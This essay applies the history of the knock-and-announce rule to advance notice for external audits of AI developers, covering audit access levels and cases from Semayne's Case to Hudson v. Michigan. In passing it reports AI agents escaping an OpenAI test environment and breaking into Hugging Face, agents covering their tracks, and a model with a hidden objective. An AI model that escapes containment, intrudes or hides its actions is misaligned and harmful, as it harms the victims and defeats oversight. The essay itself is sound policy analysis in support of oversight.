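# Advance notice for inspections of AI developers: does the knock-and-announce rule fit?

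## Audits of AI training sites and the question of warning them first

In an audit of an AI developer, people outside the company examine whether its systems and working practices are as safe and secure as it claims. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computing power they use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the word "audit" only for work that relies on deep access to non-public information. Their definition excludes tests that use only a company's publicly available product.

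When auditors need to see things inside a company, someone has to decide when to tell the company they are coming. The notice period is the time between telling a site that it faces an inspection and the inspectors' first access. An unannounced inspection has no notice period, because the site learns of it when the inspectors arrive. Under the knock-and-announce rule, long part of English and American law, police must state their authority and purpose and ask for entry before they force a door. An exception lets them skip the announcement when they have reason to believe that a warning would lead someone to destroy evidence. The rule does not govern AI audits, and it may or may not be a good model for them.

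Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed under a White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026. Their pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### What an auditor may want to see

The bulkiest item is the training cluster, meaning the linked chips, storage and networks on which a developer trains a model. From the cluster, an auditor can work out how much computing the developer could have done and compare that with what the developer says it did. For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company's records account for 6 million, the auditor still has to explain the other 1.2 million, which may be idle time, repairs,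 or an unreported training run. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They warn that it is technically hard to do well, and that in lighter audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

Compute accounting depends on logs, the records that computer systems make of what ran, who ran it, when, and with what result. Auditors can use logs to check that a company's safety tests took place as described, and logs are the main source for the chronology of an incident. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause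 investigations*. A developer does not control a victim's records, but an auditor of the developer works mostly from logs that the developer keeps. Those logs may be gone for innocent reasons, since many computer systems discard old logs automatically. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents without specifying what evidence they must keep.

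Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. An auditor who has them can study the inside of the model as well as put questions to it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not. They also trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far each could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a view of the inside when the auditors had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. But the view of the inside was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both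 results come from small classifiers that the researchers built for the purpose, so they may not carry over to frontier models. Still, they suggest that an auditor most needs to see inside the model when the company may be cheating. Even then, the auditor cannot tell from one set of weights whether the company has another that it never declared.

Documents and staff interviews provide evidence that the machines don't contain. Minutes, release checklists, internal risk assessments and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) show what the company decided and why. Interviews show whether people actually work that way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, lists staff interviews among the things an investigator needs after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, the list also includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts,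 and the means to search the training data for similar behaviour.

Few auditors will get all of this. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, each including the access of the levels below it. The dates are their January 2026 estimates, and for the upper two levels they assumed heavy investment soon.

| Level | Typical access | What can still escape the auditor | Feasible |
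|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model; written statements by the company; some interviews | Any intentional concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Samples of logs; records of computing use; decision records; interviews across departments | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Full view of all models; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
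| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, which expose later changes; short-notice and unannounced inspections of sites | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Warning a site in advance matters very little at the top of this table and a great deal at the bottom. An auditor at the first level takes the company's statements largely at face value and looks for honest errors. A company cannot hide an error it has not noticed, and if a week's warning prompts it to find and fix one, that is arguably a benefit. The fourth level is the only one where auditors try to rule out deliberate deception by a company with the means and motive to cheat, and the only one where the proposal includes unannounced inspections.

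### Four kinds of visitor

The people who might turn up at a training site differ most in what happens if the company says no.

Police officers with a warrant can enter by force if the occupant refuses to let them in. A judge has authorized the search after finding probable cause, meaning good reason to think that evidence of a crime is in the place. The knock-and-announce rule developed for officers with this power.

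Regulators carry out administrative inspections to check compliance with rules, not to search for evidence of a crime. A statute grants the power to enter and sets its limits. Some statutes let inspectors in when they show their credentials, some require them to go to court if the owner refuses, and many punish refusal. Inspectors can therefore usually compel entry, though more often through a court order or a penalty than by force.

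An auditor hired by the developer cannot compel it to do anything. Their contract sets the auditor's right to enter and any notice period. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of the work. The auditor can penalize a developer only through its report. If a company refused access without adequate justification, the proposal would have auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they would count the refusal against the company. The six signatories of the accord are about to hire auditors of this kind.

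The powers of investigators who come after an incident depend on who sends them. A government accident board may have a statutory right to demand evidence, but the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no such right and needed OpenAI's permission to enter. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days on OpenAI's premises by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. This was the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. It covered seven questions agreed beforehand. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Perrigo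 (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits and warned that this dependence could weaken the investigation. OpenAI had announced the assessment in advance, so it could not have been a surprise inspection. Congress may create a more official body under a bill proposed in November, which DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

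The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars police officers and government inspectors from unreasonable searches and seizures. To make a search reasonable, the government usually gets a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause and which names the place and the things sought. The protection covers business premises as well as homes, though courts give regulators more latitude in businesses. The amendment does not bind private people acting on their own account, so it does not apply to an auditor under contract unless the government directs the audit so closely that the auditor becomes its agent.

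### What notice is for, and what it costs

Some of the reasons for notice are physical. A training cluster is an industrial site with a heavy electrical supply and cooling plant, so visitors need an escort. A training run can also last for weeks, and visitors can spoil it by intervening clumsily in a live system.

Protecting property is probably the weightier reason for advance notice. Anyone who copies a model's weights has, for most purposes, the model. Brundage and colleagues accept that deep access could expose valuable or security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. They suggest that auditors work on site under controlled conditions, on devices that the company monitors, or in isolated "clean rooms" like those firms use to examine each other's books before a merger. Someone has to set this up and also verify the visitors' identities, since a thief could pose as an auditor to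 get the weights.

Privacy is another reason to give notice. Logs can contain ordinary users' conversations, and Goyal and colleagues list personal information and trade secrets among the main reasons companies resist access. Export controls may also restrict which foreign nationals can see certain technical information, so a company may need the auditors' names and nationalities before it can lawfully show them anything.

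Notice also helps the auditor. The engineer who understands the logging system may be on leave or work in a different city from the cluster, so an auditor who arrives unannounced may find the room locked and no one there who can explain the system.

A company could remove much of the need for long notice by preparing its site once, in advance. Checking identities and finding an escort take hours, and bringing in the right staff might take a day or two. A clean room takes far longer, but the company can build one before anyone sets the date of a visit and then keep it ready.

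However, notice also gives a company time to change what the auditor will find. Deletion is the quickest way, since one command can remove a directory of logs, though backup copies take longer to track down. Altering records is harder to do well, because a false log has to match the electricity bill, the job scheduler and other people's email. A company can also tidy up without touching any records. If it switches on a neglected safeguard the night before a visit, the auditor sees a site that normally runs differently. An exception for the destruction of evidence clearly covers deletion and should cover alteration without much difficulty, but it does not obviously cover tidying up, which may well be the most common of the three.

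Unlike notice of a house search, a notice of inspection emailed around an AI company may reach AI agents as well as people. The Decoder reports that METR's review of agents at the major developers, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including active attempts to cover their tracks. Whether an agent would act on a notice of inspection is conjecture, but the good faith of the company's managers would not rule it out.

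### The question in two parts

Should a developer get advance notice of a visit unless someone shows a reason against it? And should a risk that evidence will be destroyed be enough to withhold notice?

Someone might favour notice in every case, even when evidence is at risk, and protect the evidence by other means, such as a preservation order, which is a binding instruction to keep specified records unchanged until somebody has examined them. Someone else might prefer to give auditors continuous access, which leaves no single visit to announce, so the question of notice would matter little. If notice is the default but has an exception, the hard part is settling who decides that the risk is real, and on how much evidence. A police officer who skips the announcement may have to defend the decision before a judge, whereas a hired auditor who wants to skip it can at present rely only on the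 contract, which the company helped to write.

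## Semayne's Case: the request to open before the door is broken

Lawyers usually trace the knock-and-announce rule to *Semayne's Case*, a dispute over a debt in which nobody broke down a door. The fullest account is Coke's, in *Part Five of the Reports*, which he published while Attorney General to James I. The report is dated 1604, though American courts and writers often give 1603.

### A debt and a shut door

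Richard Gresham and George Berisford held the lease of a house in Blackfriars, London, as joint tenants, so when one died the other took the whole. Berisford owed money to Peter Semayne under a registered bond, which let a creditor go after the debtor's land and goods directly. He died with his belongings still in the house, which now belonged to Gresham alone. (Coke names Semayne as the joint tenant, evidently by mistake, since he then has the house pass to Gresham by survivorship.)

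Semayne obtained a writ against the dead man's lands and goods and told the sheriffs of London where the goods were. The sheriffs arrived with a jury, which had to make an inquiry under the writ. The door was open, but Gresham shut it before they could go in. Semayne lost the benefit of his writ and sued Gresham for the loss.

According to Blakey's *The Rule of Announcement and Unlawful Entry* (1964), two of the judges thought the sheriff could have broken in and two thought he could not. The court reached a majority against Semayne only after James I had come to the throne, a fifth judge had joined the court and the parties had argued the case again.

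### What the judges resolved

The judges started from the principle that "the house of every one is to him as his Castle and Fortress". A householder who killed a robber while defending his home committed no felony and lost nothing, whereas a man who killed someone by pure accident forfeited his goods. How far this protection held against an officer depended on whether he was acting for the King or for a private party.

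When the King was a party, as in any case of felony, the sheriff could break into a house to make an arrest or carry out the King's orders if he had no other way to enter. But he first had to state why he had come and ask the people inside to open the door. If he broke a door that they would have opened on request, he was a trespasser.

In a suit between private parties, the sheriff could enter through an open door but could not break a closed one, even after he had asked to enter and the occupant had refused. If he broke in anyway, the owner could sue him for trespass, though the seizure he made inside still stood. An auditor whose only authority is a contract is in roughly the same position, because asking for entry does not give the auditor a right to force it.

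Semayne's side argued that the sheriff needed the power to break in, because otherwise a debtor could keep everything he owned behind a shut door and never pay. They added that the sheriff was an officer of great trust, who would not abuse the power. The judges replied that in practice the sheriff sent bailiffs, "persons of little or no value", and that anyone could start a sham lawsuit as a pretext for breaking into a house, by night as well as by day. They also would not presume that a debtor kept all his wealth at home. They seem to have thought it the lesser harm for some creditors to go unpaid. An AI developer would have to be presumed to hold most of what an auditor wants, because most of the relevant logs and model weights are on systems that the developer controls.

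The protection covered the householder, his family, his own goods and any goods that were lawfully in the house. It did not cover goods moved there to keep them from the sheriff. In that case the sheriff could break in even for a private creditor, but the judges still required him to ask first and be refused by the occupant.

Coke gives two reasons for making the officer ask first. Breaking into a house does great damage, and the owner may have done nothing to deserve it. The owner may also not know about the legal process, and the judges presumed that he would obey if he had notice of it. That presumption suited a sheriff's usual errands, because the owner only had to open the door, and the furniture inside would be much the same a minute later. It works less well when the occupant can destroy what the officer came for before opening the door.

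The request also determined who was in the wrong. Semayne had alleged only in general terms that Gresham was "not unaware" of what was going on. The judges held this too vague, because a man without notice of the legal process and of the sheriff's coming may lawfully shut his own door. Once he has notice, he can no longer plead ignorance, at least where the officer is entitled to enter.

The sheriff gave his warning on the doorstep, and Coke nowhere suggests that he had to send word the day before. If an inspector did the same, the visit would count as unannounced, so *Semayne's Case* does not entitle a developer to a week's notice.

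### Older and later authorities

Coke based the rule on chapter 17 of the first Statute of Westminster, of 1275, which he took to confirm older common law. The chapter, reprinted in *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (Alexander, 1912), is about livestock. People could seize someone else's animals to make him pay what he owed, and some of them drove the animals into a castle and kept them there even when the owner offered security. The sheriff then had to solemnly demand the animals and warn the lord of the castle, if the lord was near enough for that to be convenient. If nobody gave the animals up, the King would have the castle "beaten down without Recovery". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted that phrase in *Wilson v. Arkansas* (1995), the decision that brought this history into American constitutional law.

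Coke's other authorities are weaker. He cites an old note that the King's officer may break doors if he cannot get the keys, and he infers that the officer should ask for them first. When Semayne's side relied on the same note, the judges played it down as a reporter's jotting that recorded no judgment.

Later writers mostly repeated the rule. Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, wrote that it was the "constant practice" for an officer to explain his business and demand the prisoner before breaking the door. William Hawkins wrote that the law allowed an officer to break in only when necessary, so he first had to say why he had come and ask to be let in. Sir William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were a standard work in the American colonies, said only that the sheriff may break doors "if the possession be not quietly delivered". Sir Michael Foster applied the requirement to every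 case, civil or criminal.

The courts had decided much less than these textbooks suggest. In the *Case of Richard Curtis*, in the 1750s, the judges agreed that an officer could break in after due notice to carry out a criminal warrant for a breach of the peace, but they disagreed about what he had to say. Most thought no particular words were necessary as long as the occupant knew that the officer was acting under proper authority, while the minority wanted him to explain the warrant. Blakey found that English judges never settled whether the rule covered all criminal cases, or whether it covered search warrants, which matter more here because an audit is closer to a search than to an arrest. Coke thought that a search warrant issued on mere suspicion was contrary to Magna Carta. Hale at first denied that an officer with a search warrant could break in at all, but later allowed it if the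 people inside refused his demand. According to Blakey, *Accarino v. United States* in 1949 was the first case in which an English or American court invalidated an arrest solely because the officers had failed to announce their purpose.

The new American states took over the rule with the rest of English common law, which New Jersey, New York and Virginia adopted in general terms in 1776 and 1777. Between 1780 and 1782, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania passed statutes that specifically allowed an officer to break the door of a dwelling once the occupant had refused to let him in. In *Bell v. Clapp* (1813), a New York court held that an officer with a search warrant could break in after demanding entry, since warrants would otherwise be "of little or no efficacy". The officer had announced himself, so the court did not have to decide whether he could have broken in unannounced.

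### When asking was pointless

English and American courts excused the request in several situations, most of which the U.S. Supreme Court collects in *Wilson v. Arkansas*. In 1619 an English court upheld a sheriff who broke into a house where his bailiffs had been held prisoner since an earlier attempt to seize goods. In 1833 a New York court called it a "senseless ceremony" for an officer to announce himself to a prisoner who had just escaped from him and gone home. In *Pugh v. Griffith* (1838) the judges excused the request because nobody was in the house to hear it.

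The leading American case on armed resistance is *Read v. Case*, decided in Connecticut in 1822. A man out on bail had said that he had a gun and would defend his house. The person who had stood bail for him was entitled to retake him, and a deputy sheriff sent a helper into the house without any announcement. Chief Justice Hosmer held for the majority that no demand was necessary if the man knew why they had come and had resolved to resist "even to the shedding of blood". Justice Peters dissented, pointing out that the man had not made the threat to the person who stood bail, or to the deputy once the deputy had the warrant, and that the helper had got hold of the gun beforehand. The two judges disagreed about the facts as well as the law, and the same kind of dispute is likely whenever an officer skips the warning because of what he expects the occupant to do.

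In most of these cases an announcement would have achieved nothing, because the occupant already knew or was not there. Armed resistance is a little different, because an announcement might have got somebody killed. Britain's Privy Council addressed both points in an 1843 case about a man who was firing pistols at the officers outside. It asked whether the officers were really supposed to knock and "ask him to be pleased to open it for them".

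The old exceptions did not include preventing the destruction of evidence. The closest was for the risk that a suspect would escape. In *Hawkins v. Commonwealth* (1854), Kentucky's highest court said that officers need not give notice in criminal cases, because in many of them notice would warn the offender and help him escape. An 1884 sheriffs' manual gave the same rule for felonies. Destruction of evidence poses much the same problem as escape, and a court could have extended the reasoning to cover it. Blakey lists a 1929 Indiana decision that upheld a search without notice to prevent the destruction of evidence. For this exception, *Wilson v. Arkansas* cites only cases from 1956 and 1963.

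One likely reason for the gap is what officers were looking for. A sheriff usually wanted a person, a building, or goods he could sell. A debtor who burned his own furniture would have been poorer and would still have owed the money. An auditor, by contrast, wants a developer's logs for the information in them, and the developer may be better off deleting them.

### Barns, shops and warehouses

*Semayne's Case* concerned a home, and courts soon held that other buildings had less protection. In *Penton v. Brown* (1664), an officer with a civil writ entered a barn that was not part of a dwelling, without announcing himself. The court held the entry lawful by analogy with the law of burglary, and Blakey reports that English lawyers consider the point beyond question.

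American judges extended this to commercial buildings. In *Haggerty v. Wilber* (New York, 1819), Chief Justice Spencer held that a sheriff could break into an uninhabited store to seize goods for private creditors. The protection of the home did not cover a store or barn that was separate from the house and outside its curtilage (the yard and outbuildings that belong with it).

The cases are less clear on whether the officer still had to ask first. A note to *M'Gee v. Givan* (Indiana, 1835) cites *Penton* for the view that he could break into a detached barn or outhouse without any demand. In *Burton v. Wilkinson* (Vermont, 1846), Chief Justice Williams agreed about a barn in a field but required a demand at a warehouse. The officer there, who had come for some butter, had asked the two people who held the key. The warehouse keepers objected that those two might have had the key wrongfully.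 Williams thought this made no difference, because the two could have let the officer in and he did not have to find out how they got the key. In *Clark v. Wilson* (Rhode Island, 1882), Chief Justice Durfee approved a forced entry into a shop to seize cigars and tobacco. He held that the officer only had to ask for admittance, if anyone was there to grant it, and be refused.

Blakey found only one early American case on a forced search under a warrant without any announcement, and it also concerned a commercial building. In 1856 Maine's highest court upheld a search for liquor in a railway depot, remarking that nobody had been in or around the depot whom the officer could have asked.

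The old rule was meant partly to protect a family's safety and sleep, which is a reason to treat a home differently from a warehouse. It was also meant to avoid breaking a door that someone inside would willingly open, and that purpose supports asking first at any occupied building. This second purpose would explain why judges in Vermont and Rhode Island kept the request after dropping the rest of the protection.

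Under the nineteenth-century cases a training cluster would have counted as a warehouse, though modern law protects businesses more fully. An officer with a writ could have forced the door even for a private creditor. On the stricter view he would first have had to ask whoever was there and able to let him in, unless the building was empty. At a data centre that a developer rents, that person might be the landlord's security guard. Under *Burton* a request to the guard would probably have been enough, even if nobody at the developer had heard about it.

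## Wilson v. Arkansas: entry without warning to save evidence

The evidence-destruction exception comes from drug cases. *Wilson v. Arkansas* cites two decisions for it, and in both, California police had entered a home looking for narcotics without first explaining why they were there.

### Two drug cases in California

The earlier decision is the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Maddox* (1956). An officer in Oakland had watched Eljoe Maddox's home for about a month and seen known drug users visiting it. One afternoon in June 1954 he knocked. A man's voice called "Wait a minute", and the officer heard footsteps moving away from the door. He kicked it in and caught Maddox running for the bedroom with a spoon that had traces of heroin on it. The officer had not demanded admittance or explained his purpose, though a California statute required both before an officer could break a door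 to make an arrest.

Justice Roger Traynor upheld the conviction. He wrote that suspects "have no constitutional right to destroy or dispose of evidence", and that an officer violates no basic guarantee by getting sooner to a place where he is entitled to be. But he decided the case on the older grounds of danger and escape, since an officer who hears someone retreat from the door could reasonably fear either. California's lower courts added the destruction of evidence as a ground in 1958 and 1960, as Traynor recounted in the state supreme court's *People v. Gastelo* (1967).

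His argument works only for an officer who already has the right to enter, so an announcement affects only how soon the officer gets in. It does not help a hired auditor, who needs the developer's permission to enter even if the developer is deleting logs.

The other decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ker v. California* (1963). In July 1960 Los Angeles County officers saw George Ker meet a known marijuana dealer at the spot where the dealer had supplied an undercover sergeant's contact the night before. They followed Ker until he made a U-turn and lost them. They then traced his number plate, got a passkey from his building manager and posted a man outside the window in case anyone threw evidence out. Without a warrant, the other officers quietly unlocked the door and found Ker in his living room and a two-pound brick of marijuana in the kitchen. One officer testified that he had kept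 quiet to prevent the destruction of evidence. Another said that on "many, many occasions" people had flushed drugs away before he could get in.

The justices split four to four on whether this entry was lawful. Justice Tom Clark and three others thought it was, because narcotics can be destroyed quickly and Ker's evasive driving suggested that he might be expecting the police. Clark conceded in a footnote that the Kers may not have been expecting anyone, but he thought a court should consider only what the officers had reason to believe when they went in. Justice John Marshall Harlan supplied the fifth vote to uphold the convictions, but because he thought the states should not have to meet the Fourth Amendment's standards at all. So a majority of the Court did not support the exception in 1963.

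Justice William Brennan wrote for the other four. He would have allowed an unannounced entry if the people inside already knew who the officers were and why they had come, or if the officers had good reason to think that someone inside was in imminent danger of bodily harm. He would also have allowed it to save evidence, but only if the people inside knew that someone was at the door and then did something that justified the officers in believing that an escape or the destruction of evidence was under way. The entry in *Maddox* would probably have passed this test, since the officer knocked and then heard footsteps. The entry into Ker's home did not pass, because Ker was sitting in his living room and did not know that anyone was outside.

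Brennan drew the line there for two reasons. Officers who skip the announcement when nobody knows they are coming have to assume that the suspect would respond to it by breaking the law, which he thought violated the presumption of innocence. He also thought surprise entries were dangerous, because police sometimes go to the wrong address and a householder may mistake them for burglars. His test has a practical weakness, because the drugs may be gone by the time an officer hears the toilet flush. An auditor who waits for signs of deletion could lose the logs in the same way.

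### The rule becomes part of the Fourth Amendment

In late 1992 Sharlene Wilson sold drugs several times to an informant working for the Arkansas State Police. According to testimony, she waved a semiautomatic pistol in the informant's face at one meeting and threatened to kill her if she was working for the police. The next day officers obtained warrants to search Wilson's home and arrest her and Bryson Jacobs, who lived with her and had convictions for arson and firebombing. They found the main door open and identified themselves as they opened the unlocked screen door and went in. Wilson was in the bathroom, flushing marijuana down the toilet. A jury convicted her, and she received a 32-year prison sentence. The Arkansas Supreme Court found no authority for her argument that the Fourth Amendment required officers to knock and announce before entering.

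The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 1995. Justice Clarence Thomas held that courts must consider whether officers announced themselves when deciding whether a search was reasonable, so an unannounced entry into a home can be unconstitutional. But he treated announcement as a presumption that other interests may outweigh. After discussing physical danger and escaped prisoners, he gave one sentence to evidence. He wrote that courts had indicated that police may be justified in entering unannounced when they have grounds to think someone would probably destroy the evidence "if advance notice were given". He cited only Clark's opinion in *Ker*, which had four votes, and *Maddox*, which was decided on grounds of danger and escape.

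Thomas did not list all the circumstances that would excuse officers from announcing themselves, and he left most of the details to the lower courts. He also did not decide whether the entry into Wilson's home was lawful. He wrote that the pistol, Jacobs's record and the ease of flushing drugs "may well" have justified it, but the Arkansas courts had to decide that first. Nor did he say whether prosecutors could use evidence that officers found after breaking the rule.

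Thomas used "advance notice" to mean a brief announcement at the door. The officers had planned the search and obtained their warrants without telling Wilson, and nobody suggested that they should have told her.

Several early American laws required officers to ask for entry even when they were searching for things that were easy to destroy. The ACLU's *Brief Amicus Curiae of the American Civil Liberties Union*, written for the Supreme Court's next case on the rule, cites a 1776 Massachusetts statute that made officers demand admittance before searching for forged bills, which were easy to burn. New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had the same requirement for contraband alcohol in the early 1780s. In 1791 Congress let officers inspect homes and businesses for distilled spirits, but only after asking to be let in. During Prohibition it applied the announcement rule to liquor searches, with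 no exception for liquor that someone might pour away. The brief is one side's argument, so it probably leaves out contrary evidence. Still, the early statutes suggest that lawmakers had considered the risk of destruction and wanted officers to ask anyway.

### How much suspicion officers need

Drugs are nearly always easy to flush, so if that alone excused the announcement, officers would almost never have to announce themselves in a drug case. California's attorney general asked for such a blanket exception in *Gastelo*. Los Angeles police had a warrant based on the word of an informant who had bought narcotics from Max Gastelo more than thirty times in 45 days. On the Saturday morning after Christmas 1964, they forced the front and rear doors of the apartment without knocking, pulled Gastelo out of bed and found heroin under the mattress. They had no sign that he was about to destroy it,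 and the state argued only that drug offenders in general tend to destroy evidence. Traynor, by then Chief Justice, reversed the conviction. He wrote that the police needed a particular reason for the way they entered, just as they needed one to enter at all.

Thirty years later the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the opposite view. It relied on surveys of criminal conduct, newspaper articles and other courts' opinions to assume that every felony drug search carries a high risk of violence and of lost evidence, so it let officers skip the announcement in all of them. It added that the occupants lost very little, since they had no right to refuse officers with a warrant.

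The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) unanimously rejected this blanket exception in *Richards v. Wisconsin* (excerpted in the Arizona Courts' *Case excerpts; law review articles*). Justice John Paul Stevens objected that some drug searches carry no such risk, because the only people at home may have nothing to do with the drugs, or because the type or location of the drugs may make them impossible to destroy quickly. He also thought the same reasoning would extend to other crimes until the rule became meaningless. Armed bank robbers, for example, have weapons by definition and can dispose of the money fairly easily, so they would need an exception too.

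Stevens required officers to have a reasonable suspicion, in each case, that announcing themselves "under the particular circumstances" would be dangerous or futile, or would hamper the investigation by, for example, allowing the destruction of evidence. Reasonable suspicion must rest on specific facts, but it is a lower standard than probable cause. "This showing is not high", he wrote, but the police must make it whenever someone challenges the entry.

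Richards's own case shows how little evidence can justify an unannounced entry. Police in Madison had asked for a no-knock warrant, which authorises officers to enter without announcing themselves, but the magistrate refused. They went to Steiney Richards's motel room at 3:40 in the morning, with one officer posing as a maintenance man. Richards opened the door on its chain, saw a man in uniform and slammed it. The officers waited two or three seconds and broke in. The Supreme Court upheld the entry because Richards had apparently recognised them as police and the drugs were easy to dispose of. The magistrate's refusal did not bar the entry, since he had not known what the officers would see at the door.

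Almost any log is easy to delete, so if that alone justified entry without warning, inspectors would never have to warn a developer. Under the reasoning in *Richards*, an inspector would need facts about the particular company, such as a gap in records it had already produced or an employee's report that managers were planning to delete records. Even the police in *Gastelo*, whose informant had visited the apartment repeatedly, could not point to anything suggesting that Gastelo would destroy evidence. The standard is easy to meet after a tip-off, but an auditor on a routine first visit may have no such facts and so be unable to meet it, even if the company is dishonest.

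### How long they have to wait

Officers who do announce themselves must give the occupant a reasonable time to open the door. Announcing requires little formality. In California, according to the Alameda County District Attorney's *Forcible Entry (Including Knock-Notice)*, officers can knock or ring the bell. If they do neither, they still substantially comply if it reasonably appears that someone inside knows they are there. Officers entering at several points can usually announce themselves at only one.

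The leading case on how long officers must wait after knocking is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Banks* (2003). Officers with a warrant to search for cocaine called out "police search warrant" at LaShawn Banks's apartment and knocked on the front door hard enough for officers at the back to hear. They waited 15 to 20 seconds, got no answer and broke the door open. Banks was in the shower and testified that he heard nothing until the crash. The federal appeals court ruled for him. In its *Brief for the United States*, the Justice Department stressed that the apartment was small and the search took place in the middle of the afternoon, presumably to suggest that anyone at home could have answered in time.

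The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the entry, but it measured the wait differently. Justice David Souter wrote that what counts is "imminent disposal, not travel time to the entrance", The New York Times reported. Banks being in the shower made no difference, because the officers did not know it. They did know that someone could put cocaine down a sink or toilet within seconds. Souter called the case a close one, according to The Washington Times (2003), but he thought that after 15 or 20 seconds of silence police could fairly suspect that the cocaine would be gone if they waited any longer. He added that police looking for a stolen piano might be able to spend more time making sure that they needed the battering ram.

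The justices refused to set a fixed number of seconds. They also rejected the government's argument that damage to the door was irrelevant, and said that courts should weigh all the circumstances, including how fragile the evidence is.

Under Souter's measure, a householder has only as long to comply as someone would need to destroy the drugs or other evidence. If that is less time than an honest person would need to get to the door, officers may break in on a householder who was on the way to open it. The judges in *Semayne's Case* wanted officers to ask first partly to avoid this.

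A developer can't quickly get rid of thousands of chips and a cooling plant in a training cluster, so an auditor who only wants to count the hardware is like an officer looking for a piano. The logs from the same machines may be closer to cocaine, because they could be deleted quickly. Souter's measure would therefore allow quite different waits for the hardware and the logs.

### When the knock sets off the destruction

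In *Kentucky v. King* (2011) the Supreme Court considered whether police may enter without a warrant when they caused the emergency themselves. Officers in Lexington were chasing a man who had just sold crack cocaine to an informant. They lost him in an apartment building, smelled marijuana outside the wrong door and banged on it, shouting that they were police. They heard people moving inside, thought evidence was being destroyed and kicked the door in without a warrant.

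Kentucky's highest court held that the police could not rely on an emergency that they should have expected their own knock to create. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, eight to one. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that anyone may knock on a door, and that the people inside don't have to open it or say anything. If those people start destroying evidence, the police may go in, as long as the police had not already violated the Fourth Amendment or threatened to. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that the officers could have got a warrant and that nothing had been urgent until they knocked. She feared that police would now routinely knock, listen and break in.

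The defendant won in the end. When the case went back to Kentucky, the state's highest court found that the prosecution had not proved any emergency, because the noises were the ordinary ones people make when someone bangs on their door.

*King* is about entering without a warrant, which is a separate question from whether officers who have one must announce themselves. It matters for inspections because the warning became a source of evidence. An authority could in principle try the same thing with an AI developer by sending a preservation order and watching for deletions. It would have to see a deletion as it happened and distinguish it from the routine clearing of old logs. The prosecution in Kentucky failed because it could not make a similar distinction. The authority would also have to be able to intervene at once. The officers in Lexington were outside the door, whereas an inspector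 whose visit is two weeks away could do little except record the loss.

### When officers break the rule

*Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) settled the question about remedies that Thomas had left open. Detroit police had a warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. They announced themselves, waited three to five seconds and went in through the unlocked front door. Michigan conceded that the wait was too short. Hudson wanted the court to apply the exclusionary rule, which stops prosecutors from using evidence the police obtained unlawfully.

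The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to exclude the drugs. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the knock-and-announce rule protects life and limb, because a surprised resident may use force in supposed self-defence. It also protects property, because residents can open the door before the police break it down, and privacy and dignity, because people have a moment to get dressed or out of bed. Scalia said that the rule had never protected anyone's interest in preventing the government from seeing or taking the evidence described in a warrant. Hudson could not have the drugs excluded because his complaint about the entry had nothing to do with why the police were allowed to have them.

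Scalia also thought officers had little to gain by breaking the rule. Doing so could at most keep occupants from destroying evidence or resisting violently, and reasonable suspicion of either would excuse officers from announcing anyway. If courts threw out evidence whenever officers entered too soon, officers would wait longer than the law required, and some would lose the evidence or get hurt. He relied on civil lawsuits and police discipline to deter violations.

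Part of this argument is hard to reconcile with the evidence-destruction exception. The majority reasoned that police with a valid warrant would have found the drugs whether they waited or not. But if a longer wait would have given Hudson time to flush them, the police found the drugs only because they broke the rule. Traynor had already written in *Maddox* that what a search turns up may sometimes depend on whether the officer complied, and that in other cases nobody will be able to tell.

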